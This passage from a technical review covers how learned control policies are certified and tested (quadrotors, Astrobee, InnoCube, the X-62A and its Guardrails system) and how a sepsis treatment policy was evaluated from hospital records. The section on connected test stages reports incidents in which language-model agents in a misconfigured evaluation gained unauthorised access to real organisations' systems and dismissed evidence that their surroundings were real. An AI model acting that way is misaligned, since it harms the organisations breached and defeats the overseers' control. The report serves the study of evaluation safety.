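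| SAC with a Lyapunov-based reward | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| SAC with a Lagrangian penalty | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC correcting the linear controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |

The four baselines reached similar total rewards in training, so these differences were hard to predict from their learning curves. In the enlarged quadrotor region, the worst run of the loop's policy had a reward of 460, compared with 5.5 for the worst run of SAC with a Lagrangian penalty.

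The comparison favours the loop in some ways. The loop selected the enlarged regions because its own policies passed there, so the results for the starting regions are the fairer test. The loop could also retrain on failures, which the baselines could not. It also used far more computing power. For the quadrotor, it ran for 14 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, while each baseline ran for about 10 hours on one core. The results are good evidence for the whole procedure, but they do not show that evolution strategies are better than SAC.

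Developers can also run the test on policies that someone else trained. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci applied it to 25 published policies for four simulated robots that walk or hop. Only six passed, although the test covered safety alone. Their own method produced a humanoid policy that passed, and its guaranteed reward was higher than the average rewards reported for ten other algorithms. They write that the humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state", but the certificate would still hold if it fell in up to 1 percent of scenarios. The DeepMind humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes would have a 99.6 percent chance of completing 459 runs without a fall.

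### What the certificate assumes

The certificate applies only to the distribution of scenarios used in the test. For the quadrotor, starting states are drawn uniformly from a 12-dimensional ellipsoid, and almost all of the volume of such a shape is near its surface. An ellipsoid with axes half as long contains only 1/4,096 of the volume, or about 0.02 percent. A policy could therefore fail from every starting state in this inner region and still easily meet the 1 percent limit, even though a drone that takes off normally might always start there. Such a policy is unlikely, because runs that start further out pass through the middle on their way to the target. Still, if the drone will usually start under different conditions from those in the test, developers need to repeat the test under those conditions.

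Each run also has a fixed length, and the certificate does not cover what happens afterwards. It also does not cover a long series of flights. If each flight is like one scenario and has a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 100 flights is 63 percent.

Finally, the runs take place in a simulator and test only the written constraints. The limits on horizontal position let the drone move within a space 8 metres wide, but the indoor cage used for the real flights is only 4 metres wide. The certificate therefore does not rule out a collision with the cage wall.

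### Repeated attempts

The 99 percent confidence applies to one test, but the loop tests many policies. Suppose it tries 50 policies that each fail slightly more than 1 percent of the time. Each has almost a 1 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 39 percent. Growing the region makes such cases more likely, because the program keeps enlarging it until no policy it finds can pass, and so ends up testing policies with failure rates close to the limit.

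Curcio and colleagues restart the test after each retraining and state that the guarantee applies only to the final policy that passes. Restarting prevents an earlier policy's successful runs from counting towards a later policy, but it does not correct for the number of attempts, and they describe no other correction. The correctness proof in *SMC-ES* also omits this correction, since it applies the statistical theorem only to the last test.

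Alamo and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to make the test slightly longer at each attempt. For example, the tester can give attempt number k an error allowance of

δₖ = 6δ / (π²k²)

These allowances add up to at most δ over any number of attempts, because the sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6. With ε and δ at 1 percent, the first test needs 508 runs, the tenth 966 and the fiftieth 1,287. The extra runs add little computation to a procedure that already uses thousands of hours of processor time.

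The missing correction probably does little harm here. A policy that fails in 2 percent of scenarios has a 0.009 percent chance of passing 459 runs, so even with 50 attempts, the chance of accepting a policy this bad is below 0.5 percent. The tests may also be longer than necessary. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci report that theirs took well over 1,000 runs at the same settings. A test of 1,000 runs would allow about 230 attempts at an overall confidence of 99 percent. But readers can rely on the stated confidence only if the developers report the number of attempts and the length of each test.

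A related problem arises when testers check one policy's results after every run and stop when they like the answer. Some statistical bounds remain valid when testers do this. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculated a lower bound on a policy's average performance at each of 2,000 steps, and the bound was correct at every step in 218 of 220 simulated runs.

### Trials on the real machines

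Curcio and colleagues tested three controllers on a real Cartpole and a real quadrotor: the linear controller, a policy from the loop, and a second policy that the loop had trained with random noise in its observations and actions. They left out the SAC policies, none of which had passed the statistical test.

On Cartpole, starting 28 centimetres from the target, the noise-trained policy settled in 85 steps, or 1.7 seconds. The other learned policy took 941 steps and the linear controller 967. With a large fan blowing on the machine, the noise-trained policy settled in 62 steps and the linear controller in 118, while the other learned policy did not settle within the 1,000 steps of the run. Both learned policies had passed a test with the same ε and δ, so the test results did not predict this difference.

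In the flight cage, the quadrotor had to visit a series of points. Both learned policies completed the course with and without the fan. The noise-trained policy flew more smoothly and stayed closer to the path, while the other was faster. The linear controller was slow without the fan and failed with it.

Curcio and colleagues also propose using the size of the region to judge whether a policy is ready for the real machine. They compared the final policies with those from the first stage, which had passed the test only in the small starting region. On Cartpole, the first-stage policy without noise training failed to stabilise the pole, and the noise-trained one succeeded but was less steady than its final version. For the quadrotor, they used Gazebo, a more detailed simulator that the drone's manufacturer had set up to match the real machine. The final policies completed the course there,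 but neither first-stage policy did, and the noise-trained one crashed.

These failures show that a certificate is of little use if its region is too small for the task. Each time the drone reaches a point and receives a new target, its distance from the target jumps, which may put it outside a small region. The evidence that the region's size predicts real performance is weaker, because the comparison covers only two stages of training on two machines. The final policies had also trained for longer and on more scenarios, which alone could explain the improvement.

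### Loops with a formal verifier

*Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues, puts a formal verifier in the training loop instead of random tests. It divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the box as its input instead of the exact state, so the network chooses the same action everywhere in a box. For a car on a hill, a box might contain all positions from −1.0 to −0.8 and all velocities from −0.5 to −0.3. A program uses the equations of motion to work out which boxes the car can reach from each box. The result is a finite model, and a model checker can examine every path through it. If a path breaks the specification, the program splits the boxes where this happens into smaller ones, trains the policy further and checks again.

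When this loop succeeds, the guarantee covers every state in the model and allows no probability of failure. It can also include liveness properties, such as the car eventually reaching the top. On six standard control tasks, the policies were easier to verify than conventionally trained ones and earned competitive rewards. However, the method requires known equations of motion without random disturbances. As with the grid for ACAS Xu, the number of boxes can grow quickly with the number of state variables. Trainify limits this growth by starting with large boxes and splitting only those where verification fails.

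Jin and colleagues doubted that alternating training and verification would make ordinary networks more reliable, because changing the parameters to fix one fault can unpredictably cause others. The quadrotor study gives some reason for optimism, because its loop found policies that passed. The loop keeps all earlier failures in the training set and repeats the whole test after each change.

An over-approximating verifier also gives less reliable feedback for training than random testing, because some of the violations it reports may never occur, while every failure in a random test did occur in the simulator. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by training against the verifier's calculation, but their proof for a drone covers only 15 steps, so developers might accept a statistical certificate for longer flights.

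### Keeping the check independent

Engineers usually want a check to be independent of the design, so that one mistake does not affect both. In the quadrotor loop, the random samples remain independent. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) similarly draws separate "design" and "validation" samples in each round.

But training and testing use the same simulator, choice of scenarios and definition of failure. If the simulated rotors respond faster than real ones, the policy can learn to rely on this and still pass the test. More rounds do not help, because the loop searches for any policy that passes, including one that exploits the simulator's errors. Trainify has the same weakness, since it trains and verifies with the same equations.

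Developers can restore some independence by freezing the finished policy and testing it once more on 459 new scenarios. Because this is a single attempt on a fixed policy, a pass supports 99 percent confidence without any correction. If the policy fails and the developers retrain it, the next test counts as a second attempt.

A final test in the same simulator would still miss that simulator's own errors, so it is valuable to test in a second simulator from another source. Tests in Gazebo revealed flaws in the first-stage quadrotor policies, which had passed in the original simulator. But Curcio and colleagues flew each final policy only three times in Gazebo before moving to the real drone. By the formula above, three failure-free runs rule out only failure probabilities above 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Certifying a policy in Gazebo as strongly as in the original simulator would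 again take at least 459 runs.

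## From simulation to the real world on a space station and a fighter aircraft

Curcio and colleagues took little risk when they moved from Gazebo to the real quadrotor after only three flights, because the drone flew in a cage. A fighter aircraft cannot fly in a cage, and a robot on a space station works near astronauts and costly equipment. Developers of these machines usually test a policy in several stages, each more realistic and more expensive than the last, and try to find every fault at the cheapest stage that can reveal it.

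The US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) followed this approach in APIARY, an experiment in which a learned policy flew a robot inside the International Space Station on 27 May 2025. The robot was one of NASA's Astrobees, cubes about 30 centimetres wide that use electric fans to move and turn in any direction. Winget (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space*, reports that the team had only three months to prepare. The team trained the policy entirely in simulation because it could not send a robot into orbit just for training.

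### Training with random targets and masses

The sim-to-real gap can arise because a simulator uses a wrong value, such as for the robot's mass, leaves out an effect, such as a delay between a command and the response, or gives the policy better measurements than real sensors can. A policy that keeps measuring its own motion can correct some of these errors. If the robot is heavier than expected, it speeds up more slowly, and the policy can keep pushing. Delays are harder to correct. A robot that moves at 10 centimetres per second and brakes one second late overshoots by 10 centimetres, the most that Astrobee's flight software tolerates.

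One common remedy is domain randomization, which varies the simulated conditions at random during training so that the policy cannot rely on any exact value. It prepares the policy only for the conditions that the developers thought to vary. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) varied the robot's mass because they did not know whether it would be carrying extra equipment.

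Their policy is a small network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. It receives the robot's speed, its rotation rate and its distance from the target position and orientation, and it outputs a force and a torque. For position and for orientation, the robot earns a reward of

scale × [ 1 − tanh(error / tolerance) ]

minus a penalty for moving fast. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the reward is highest at the target. With a tolerance of 0.1 metres, a robot 0.1 metres away earns 24 percent of the full position reward, and one half a metre away earns less than a hundredth of a percent. Far from the target, the robot therefore gets almost no indication of which direction is right.

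The team trained ten thousand simulated robots in parallel on a curriculum of 22 increasingly difficult levels. At the first level, the target was always in the same place and the robot had its normal mass of 9.1 kilograms. At the last, each coordinate of the target varied by up to 1.5 metres and the mass by up to 1.5 kilograms. A robot moved up a level after keeping its reward above a threshold for long enough.

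The table shows how often three policies reached a random target in the training simulator, to within 0.1 metres and 20 degrees.

| Policy | Normal mass | Mass varied by up to 2 kg | Mass varied by up to 9.1 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 9.8% | 9.7% | 8.9% |
| Curriculum (the policy that flew) | 92.0% | 91.9% | 89.2% |
| Curriculum with wider mass variation | 95.4% | 94.3% | 92.1% |

The table suggests that the curriculum helped the policies learn the task, rather than making them robust to changes in mass, as Stewart and colleagues conclude. The policy trained without a curriculum failed about as often at the normal mass as at other masses, so it had not learned the task. Wider mass variation in training improved the success rate everywhere, but the resulting policy lost slightly more accuracy than the flown one when the mass changed (3.3 percentage points compared with 2.8).

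The policy that flew missed 8 percent of its targets even in the simulator where it had trained. That miss rate was a reason to expect some failures in orbit, although a miss is not necessarily dangerous.

### What each test stage could reveal

| Stage | What it added | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | Thousands of random targets and masses | The robot's flight software and hardware |
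| NASA's Gazebo simulator | The flight software and a comparison with the standard controller | Real fans, sensors and onboard computer |
| Granite table | The real hardware | Vertical movement and two of the three rotations |
| Space station | Free movement in all directions | Time for many trials |

A second simulator can show whether a policy exploits a quirk of the first, and it can also expose simple integration errors, such as a force with the wrong sign. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*, replaced only the standard controller in NASA's software with the learned policy. They had both controllers move the robot half a metre away from its dock. The learned policy slightly overshot the target, drifted further sideways and ended up noticeably rotated, whereas the standard controller made only small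 errors.

The two simulators were not completely independent, because the team had exported its model of the robot, including the mass, from NASA's simulator to the training simulator. Any mistake in that model would have appeared in both.

Stewart and colleagues also used Gazebo to test whether learning had the expected benefit over the standard controller. When they removed 7 of the robot's 9.1 kilograms, the standard controller began to oscillate on its way to the target. Overall, though, they found the learned policies only about as robust as the standard controller.

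The next stage took place at NASA's Ames Research Center, where a robot identical to those in orbit floats on air bearings over a granite table two metres square. It can slide almost without friction and turn about its vertical axis, but it cannot rise, roll or pitch. This stage could show whether the policy fitted into the onboard computer's spare capacity and whether the real fans responded as expected. The robot completed a 0.3-metre move within the tolerances and showed the same kind of sideways drift as in simulation. It also completed the undocking manoeuvre with and without its mechanical arm, which tested the effect of extra mass on real hardware.

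The team retrained the policy when a stage revealed a problem. Strictly speaking, each new version has to repeat the earlier stages.

### Seven minutes in orbit

The flight lasted about seven minutes, and the robot attempted eight manoeuvres. It left its dock, turned 20 degrees one way and then the other, moved half a metre, and flew to a point in front of the dock. The first docking attempt failed. The robot returned to the starting point for docking, and the second attempt succeeded even though the ground team had lost its signal.

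During the failed attempt, the robot's position error exceeded a limit the team had set for the learned policy. The software detected this and automatically handed control to the standard controller, which held the robot in place until a human operator ordered another attempt. This fallback controller prevented a possible collision.

Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause, but they suspect that the robot's position estimate was wrong, possibly because the station itself was moving. The fallback protects less well against such an error than against a bad policy, because the standard controller uses the same position estimate. A large enough error could have caused both controllers to steer the robot wrongly.

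The flight also showed a small sim-to-real gap. The policy slightly overshot the undocking target in NASA's simulator but undershot it in orbit, though still within the tolerance. It was again less accurate than the standard controller, but Chapin and colleagues compared it with an ideal simulated run of that controller, not with another flight.

In NRL's announcement, Winget wrote that the algorithms "performed flawlessly on their first attempt", which is inconsistent with the failed docking. Even if all eight manoeuvres had succeeded, they would be weak evidence of reliability. If they were independent trials of equal difficulty, one failure in eight would rule out only failure probabilities above 47 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Chapin and colleagues describe their work as a demonstration of feasibility and leave "verifiable safety guarantees" to future research.

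### A satellite with unresponsive wheels

Randomized training got a harder test a few months later on InnoCube, a German satellite weighing 4.2 kilograms. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, trained a policy to turn the satellite by speeding up or slowing down three small internal wheels, which pushes the satellite the opposite way. During training, they varied the satellite's resistance to rotation by up to 15 percent and its starting rotation by up to 5 degrees per second on each axis. They also measured the noise of sensors identical to the satellite's in a vacuum chamber and trained with noise 20 percent higher.

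In orbit, the wheels had faults that the simulator did not include. They did not respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after the power came on, and sometimes also when they were turning slowly. The measured wheel speed could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute when the real speed had not changed. Djebko and colleagues deliberately left the policy as it was, instead of adding these faults to the simulator and retraining, to see whether it would work despite the faults.

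The policy transferred only partly from simulation to the satellite. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) reports that it brought all three axes to within one degree of the target in seven out of seven trials, compared with three out of seven for the satellite's standard controller. But it held the target for only 24 to 76 seconds of each two-minute trial, compared with 82 to 104 seconds in simulation. The comparison with the standard controller also favors the policy, because engineers had tuned that controller by hand for a mission with much looser requirements. The satellite estimated its orientation using only its own rotation sensors, so the results do not show any drift in those sensors.

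A separate program called the Safety Cage ran alongside the policy. If the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis, or if a wheel exceeded its speed limit, the program switched the policy off and sent no further commands. InnoCube can then drift safely because the solar panels on all its long sides generate enough power even while it tumbles.

Safety limits also change the conditions under which a policy works. The first version of the policy had trained without a limit on rotation speed, so a large turn could have made the Safety Cage switch it off. Djebko and colleagues therefore trained it further with a penalty for rotating faster than 10 degrees per second, which left a margin below the Safety Cage's limit.

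### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified so that software can fly it and so that it can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, learned agents flew it for the first time, after training in simulation. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes these flights in *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The agents behaved somewhat differently than they had in simulation, but the testers had no major problems. An aircraft cannot switch off its controls and drift, but the X-62A carried a safety pilot who could take over. This allowed the programme to skip a planned intermediate stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more.

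The agents first fought simulated opponents. In 2023, they flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres and moving on to head-on attacks. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

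That is an average of nearly 5,000 changed lines per flight, so the 21 flights were not 21 trials of the same agent. They are better evidence about the protection around the agents, which included the pilots and automatic safety trips that take control away from the agent when the aircraft reaches a preset limit. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said this system allowed the team to test an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours. Without such protection, engineers would have had to re-examine each new agent much more thoroughly before letting it fly the aircraft.

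The flights have since become more realistic. In *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a military test pilot pointed out that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. In April 2026, an agent used live infrared sensor data to intercept another aircraft, a T-38 jet according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. It completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, as reported in Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Even if no attempts failed, 27 independent successes would rule out only failure probabilities above about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

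Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that another programme that month tested an outside developer's agent and improved rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators.

Engineers have also begun to measure the sim-to-real gap during flight. In tests announced in February 2026, student test pilots flew Lockheed Martin's missile-evasion agents at more than 100 test points. The agents had already completed billions of simulated missions and undergone trials in a detailed F-16 simulator. The Aviationist, an aviation news site, reports that the students also evaluated software that checks how closely an agent's behaviour in the air matches its behaviour in simulation. Such software could detect unfamiliar conditions before the aircraft reaches a safety limit.

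In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with an add-on kit that leaves the aircraft's core software unchanged. The pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. The programme's manager acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it.

### Trusting the protection instead of the agent

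The X-62A flights and shields rely on the same safety argument. If a separate system reliably prevents every dangerous action, the agent can be new, unpredictable or even badly designed without making the aircraft unsafe. Engineers then have to examine only the protective system, which is simpler than the agent and changes less often.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues built a system of this kind called Guardrails and tested it on the X-62A in September 2024. A traditional safety trip switches abruptly from the pilot or agent to a backup manoeuvre. As Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, explain, Guardrails makes the change gradually. Its backup manoeuvre for staying inside a permitted area is a level 180-degree turn. During flight, it repeats these steps:

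1. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft began the backup manoeuvre now.
2. It calculates the safety margin h, the closest that the predicted path comes to breaking a limit. The margin also has to take account of whether the aircraft completes the manoeuvre in time.
3. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = exp(−β max(0, h))

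The constant β sets how early the system intervenes. With β = 1, a margin of 3 gives the backup 5 percent of the control, a margin of 0.7 gives it about half, and a margin of 0 gives it full control. Singletary and colleagues proved that the aircraft then stays within its limits if it moves as the model predicts and the backup manoeuvre leads to a state where the aircraft can remain safe.

In five flights, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, location and g-force. The aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in the altitude test and did not cross the boundary in the location tests. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. These tests are stronger evidence than ordinary flights, in which the protection might never have to act.

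A human pilot flew the aircraft in all these tests. A related system had earlier protected a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), the system steered an X-62A model around another aircraft.

### Where the protection can fail

The flights with Guardrails also revealed weaknesses in the argument. The g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the model of how the aircraft responds to commands was too simple. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. Singletary and colleagues suggest limiting commands more strictly or modeling the response better. They accept that the guarantee depends on the model, but cite work on robots in which protection based on very simple models worked in practice.

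In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and Guardrails did not prevent this because none of its limits covered speed loss. Like the water tank's shield, Guardrails enforces only the written requirements, so an agent could respect every limit and still attack the wrong target.

The protection must also act early enough. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 300 feet per second and can accelerate upwards at about 97 feet per second squared, or 3 g. Stopping the descent takes

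300² / (2 × 97) ≈ 464 feet

and each second of delay adds another 300 feet. A safety trip set 500 feet above the minimum altitude would work only if the aircraft responded within about an eighth of a second. A higher trip point leaves more time but restricts what the agent can do. Guardrails faces the same compromise. It intervened relatively far from the minimum altitude, and when the pilot kept pushing against the limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control shifted back and forth.

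A safety pilot also needs time to notice a problem. If the 1,200 miles per hour in the dogfights was the speed at which the two aircraft approached each other, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in just over a second. The military is developing these agents for uncrewed aircraft, which will have no pilot on board to take over, so an agent's good record with a safety pilot does not transfer to them.

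### Test stages that were connected to the real world

Staged testing assumes that mistakes in an early stage have no effect outside it. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic discovered that this assumption had failed in some of its tests of language-model agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers. The testers had told the agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. In four incidents, the agents gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

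In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. It blamed both the misconfiguration and the agents' tendency to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real. The isolation was more important because the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the agents could do.

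When Astrobee's policy made a mistake in the training simulator, it did not turn the real robot's fans. A software agent, however, may use the same commands in a test as in real work, so a network setting can be the only difference between the two. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on that one layer of protection. Anthropic now asks testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor each run so that they can stop it. It also wants them to instruct the agent to stay within the permitted limits rather than tell it that it has no internet access, which may turn out to be false.

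## Evaluating a sepsis treatment policy from hospital records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new treatment policy would do, using hospitals' detailed records of what doctors did and what happened to their patients. Hospitals cannot test such a policy in the stages that worked for Astrobee and the X-62A, because no simulator predicts how a very ill patient will respond to a drug accurately enough to replace real patients, and trying out doses to see who survives would be unethical.

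Much of this research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow blood vessels), but they disagree about how much of each to give and when.

### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a policy for these decisions in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The policy, called the AI Clinician, recommends a dose of fluids and a dose of vasopressors every four hours. The team developed it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston hospital, from the MIMIC-III database, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units in the United States.

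They turned the Boston records into an MDP:

- **States.** A clustering algorithm sorted the four-hour periods into 750 groups of similar patients, using 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Death and discharge are two further states.
- **Actions.** Each treatment has five dose levels, including none, which makes 25 combinations.
- **Transition probabilities.** The team counted how often each action led from one state to another. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy could recommend only treatments that doctors gave fairly often.
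- **Reward.** The policy receives +100 at the end if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

A program then used dynamic programming to calculate the best policy for this model, as engineers did for ACAS Xu. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors had given. It recommended vasopressors 30 percent of the time, while the doctors had given them 17 percent of the time.

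On the test records, the policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Without discounting, a value V corresponds to a death rate of (100 − V)/200, and discounting lowers the rate for a given V. A value of 84.5 therefore means that at most 8 percent of patients would die, whereas 16.4 percent of the patients in the test records died in hospital. If the estimate were accurate, the policy would halve deaths from a condition for which, as the paper notes, new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

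### Weighting each patient's history

The estimate comes from importance sampling, which testers also use to measure rare failures in simulators. Here it gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen:

1. For each state s, count how often doctors chose each action a. This gives an estimate of the doctors' policy, π_b(a | s).
2. For each decision in a patient's history, divide the probability that the new policy π_e would have made it by the probability that the doctors would. If the new policy would choose a dose 40 percent of the time and doctors chose it 20 percent of the time, the ratio is 2.
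3. Multiply the ratios for all the decisions in the history:

w = Πₜ π_e(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

4. Multiply each patient's outcome R by the weight w, and average over all N patients:

V̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ Rᵢ

With enough patients, this average approaches the new policy's true value, as long as doctors sometimes chose each action the policy might choose and the states include everything relevant to the decision.

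An accurate estimate can require a very large number of patients. Suppose the new policy always recommends one particular action, and doctors chose that action half the time. Each matching decision then has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, and a single mismatch makes the patient's weight 0. Over 20 steps, the probability of a complete match is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, and a patient who does match has a weight of about a million. Among 79,073 patients, there is a 93 percent chance that nobody matches and the estimate is 0. If one patient matches, the estimate is about +1,300 or −1,300, although the true value must lie between −100 and 100.

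Researchers therefore usually divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This version, which Komorowski and colleagues used, keeps the estimate within the possible range. But it is biased when few patients match, and with a single match the estimate equals that patient's outcome.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including three of the AI Clinician's developers, measured the problem on a similar set of MIMIC-III records in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Even under a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action, only 167 did.

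The matching patients also had unusually short histories, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients, because a short history has fewer chances of a mismatch. This selection effect was most obvious for a policy of never giving either treatment. It appeared to outperform the doctors because the only patients who matched it were those well enough to need no treatment.

Komorowski and colleagues reduced the number of zero weights by assuming that the AI Clinician follows its own recommendation 99 percent of the time and chooses another action 1 percent of the time. Every patient then counts, though some count very little. If the 1 percent is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a mismatch on an action that doctors chose 10 percent of the time has a ratio of about 0.004, compared with 1.98 for a match in the example. Replacing one match with such a mismatch divides a patient's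 weight by about 475. In the 20-step example, only one or two of the 79,073 patients would have a single mismatch, and they would largely determine the result.

### Confidence bounds and doubly robust estimates

Developers can ask for a lower bound on the new policy's value instead of a single estimate. A strict bound for the survival rate follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. With confidence 1 − δ,

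true rate ≥ estimated rate − w_max √( ln(1/δ) / 2N )

where w_max is the largest possible weight. In the example, with 79,073 patients and 95 percent confidence, the last term is about 4,600. Survival rates lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is useless.

Komorowski and colleagues used bootstrapping, which needs less data. A program repeatedly draws a new sample of patients from the records, recalculates the estimate each time, and uses the spread of the estimates as the uncertainty. They built 500 policies and chose the one with the highest lower bound. However, bootstrapping only reuses patients already in the records, so if 25 patients match and all survived, every new sample contains only survivors and the lower bound is a perfect score.

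Choosing the best of 500 policies also favours those that scored well by chance, much as repeated attempts did in the quadrotor certification. The test on other hospitals' records corrects for this, but not for biases that affect the evaluation on both sets of records.

Doubly robust estimates combine importance weights with a model that predicts outcomes. Suppose 100 similar patients each need one decision, and the new policy would give all of them a drug that doctors gave to half of them. The model predicts that 80 percent will survive with the drug, but only 35 of the 50 treated patients did, five fewer than predicted. Each treated patient has a weight of 2, so the correction is 2 × (−5) / 100 = −0.10, and the estimate becomes 70 percent. If the model had correctly predicted 70 percent, the correction would have been zero even with the wrong weights. The estimate is therefore right on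 average if either the model or the weights are right.

Over many steps, the correction again depends on the few patients whose treatment matched the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues found that the estimate was then too high because the model's values were too high. Their model valued the learned policy at about 70, but with their stronger discount and a typical length of stay, a policy under which nobody died would score only about 50. The learned policy appeared better than the doctors in the doubly robust estimate, but not when they used weights alone.

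### Hidden confounding

A confounder is something that affects both the treatment and the outcome. If the records omit it, no amount of data will correct the estimate. For example, suppose 200 patients have the same recorded state, but doctors can see at the bedside that half are severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 80 of the 100 severe patients and 20 of the 100 mild ones. The drug has no effect, so half of the severe patients and a tenth of the mild ones die with or without it.

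| | Severe | Mild | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 80 | 20 | 40 + 2 = 42 of 100 |
| Untreated | 20 | 80 | 10 + 8 = 18 of 100 |

Off-policy evaluation predicts that 18 percent of patients would die if doctors never gave the drug. The true figure is 30 percent, the same as the current death rate. If the records included severity, the evaluation would weight each untreated severe patient by 1/0.2 = 5 and each untreated mild patient by 1/0.8 = 1.25, and its estimate would be correct.

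Gottesman and colleagues point out that statistics alone cannot show whether the records contain every confounder, so developers need doctors' judgement. Clustering patients into states can also discard information in the records. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated the clustering with 100 states and a different random start, the new policies agreed with the original one on only 26 percent of treatment choices.

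Confounding weakens another piece of evidence for the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues reported that patients whose doses were closest to its recommendations had the lowest mortality. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses seems to do well on this test.

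### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment in the 2018 paper's results. They also argued that the evaluation barely tests a policy on difficult cases, because it ignores patients for whom the policy disagrees with the doctors.

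In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician does not benefit in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressors than the doctors gave. This difference shows that the AI Clinician is not simply a no-drug policy, but it does not show that the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations are typical. They also accepted that the records provide little evidence about the most important decisions, which are those on which the policy and the doctors differ.

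Jeter and colleagues also criticised the four-hour steps. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The average for that period may look normal, so the policy could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data.

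The reply made a stronger case against the attempt to reproduce the policy. Jeter and colleagues had trained their own version on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and they presented one patient for whom it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different policy, trained on different patients, and that one example proves little.

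They also defended their patient model by simulating 2.5 million histories under the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47 percent, compared with 22.5 percent in the records. This is a good check of the model under that policy, but it does not test the model's predictions for a different one.

Both sides agreed that the AI Clinician should not yet treat patients. Komorowski and colleagues called it "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and said it needed prospective trials, which follow patients from the start of treatment. The university's 2018 announcement had been more optimistic, with the headline *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

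### When to start vasopressin

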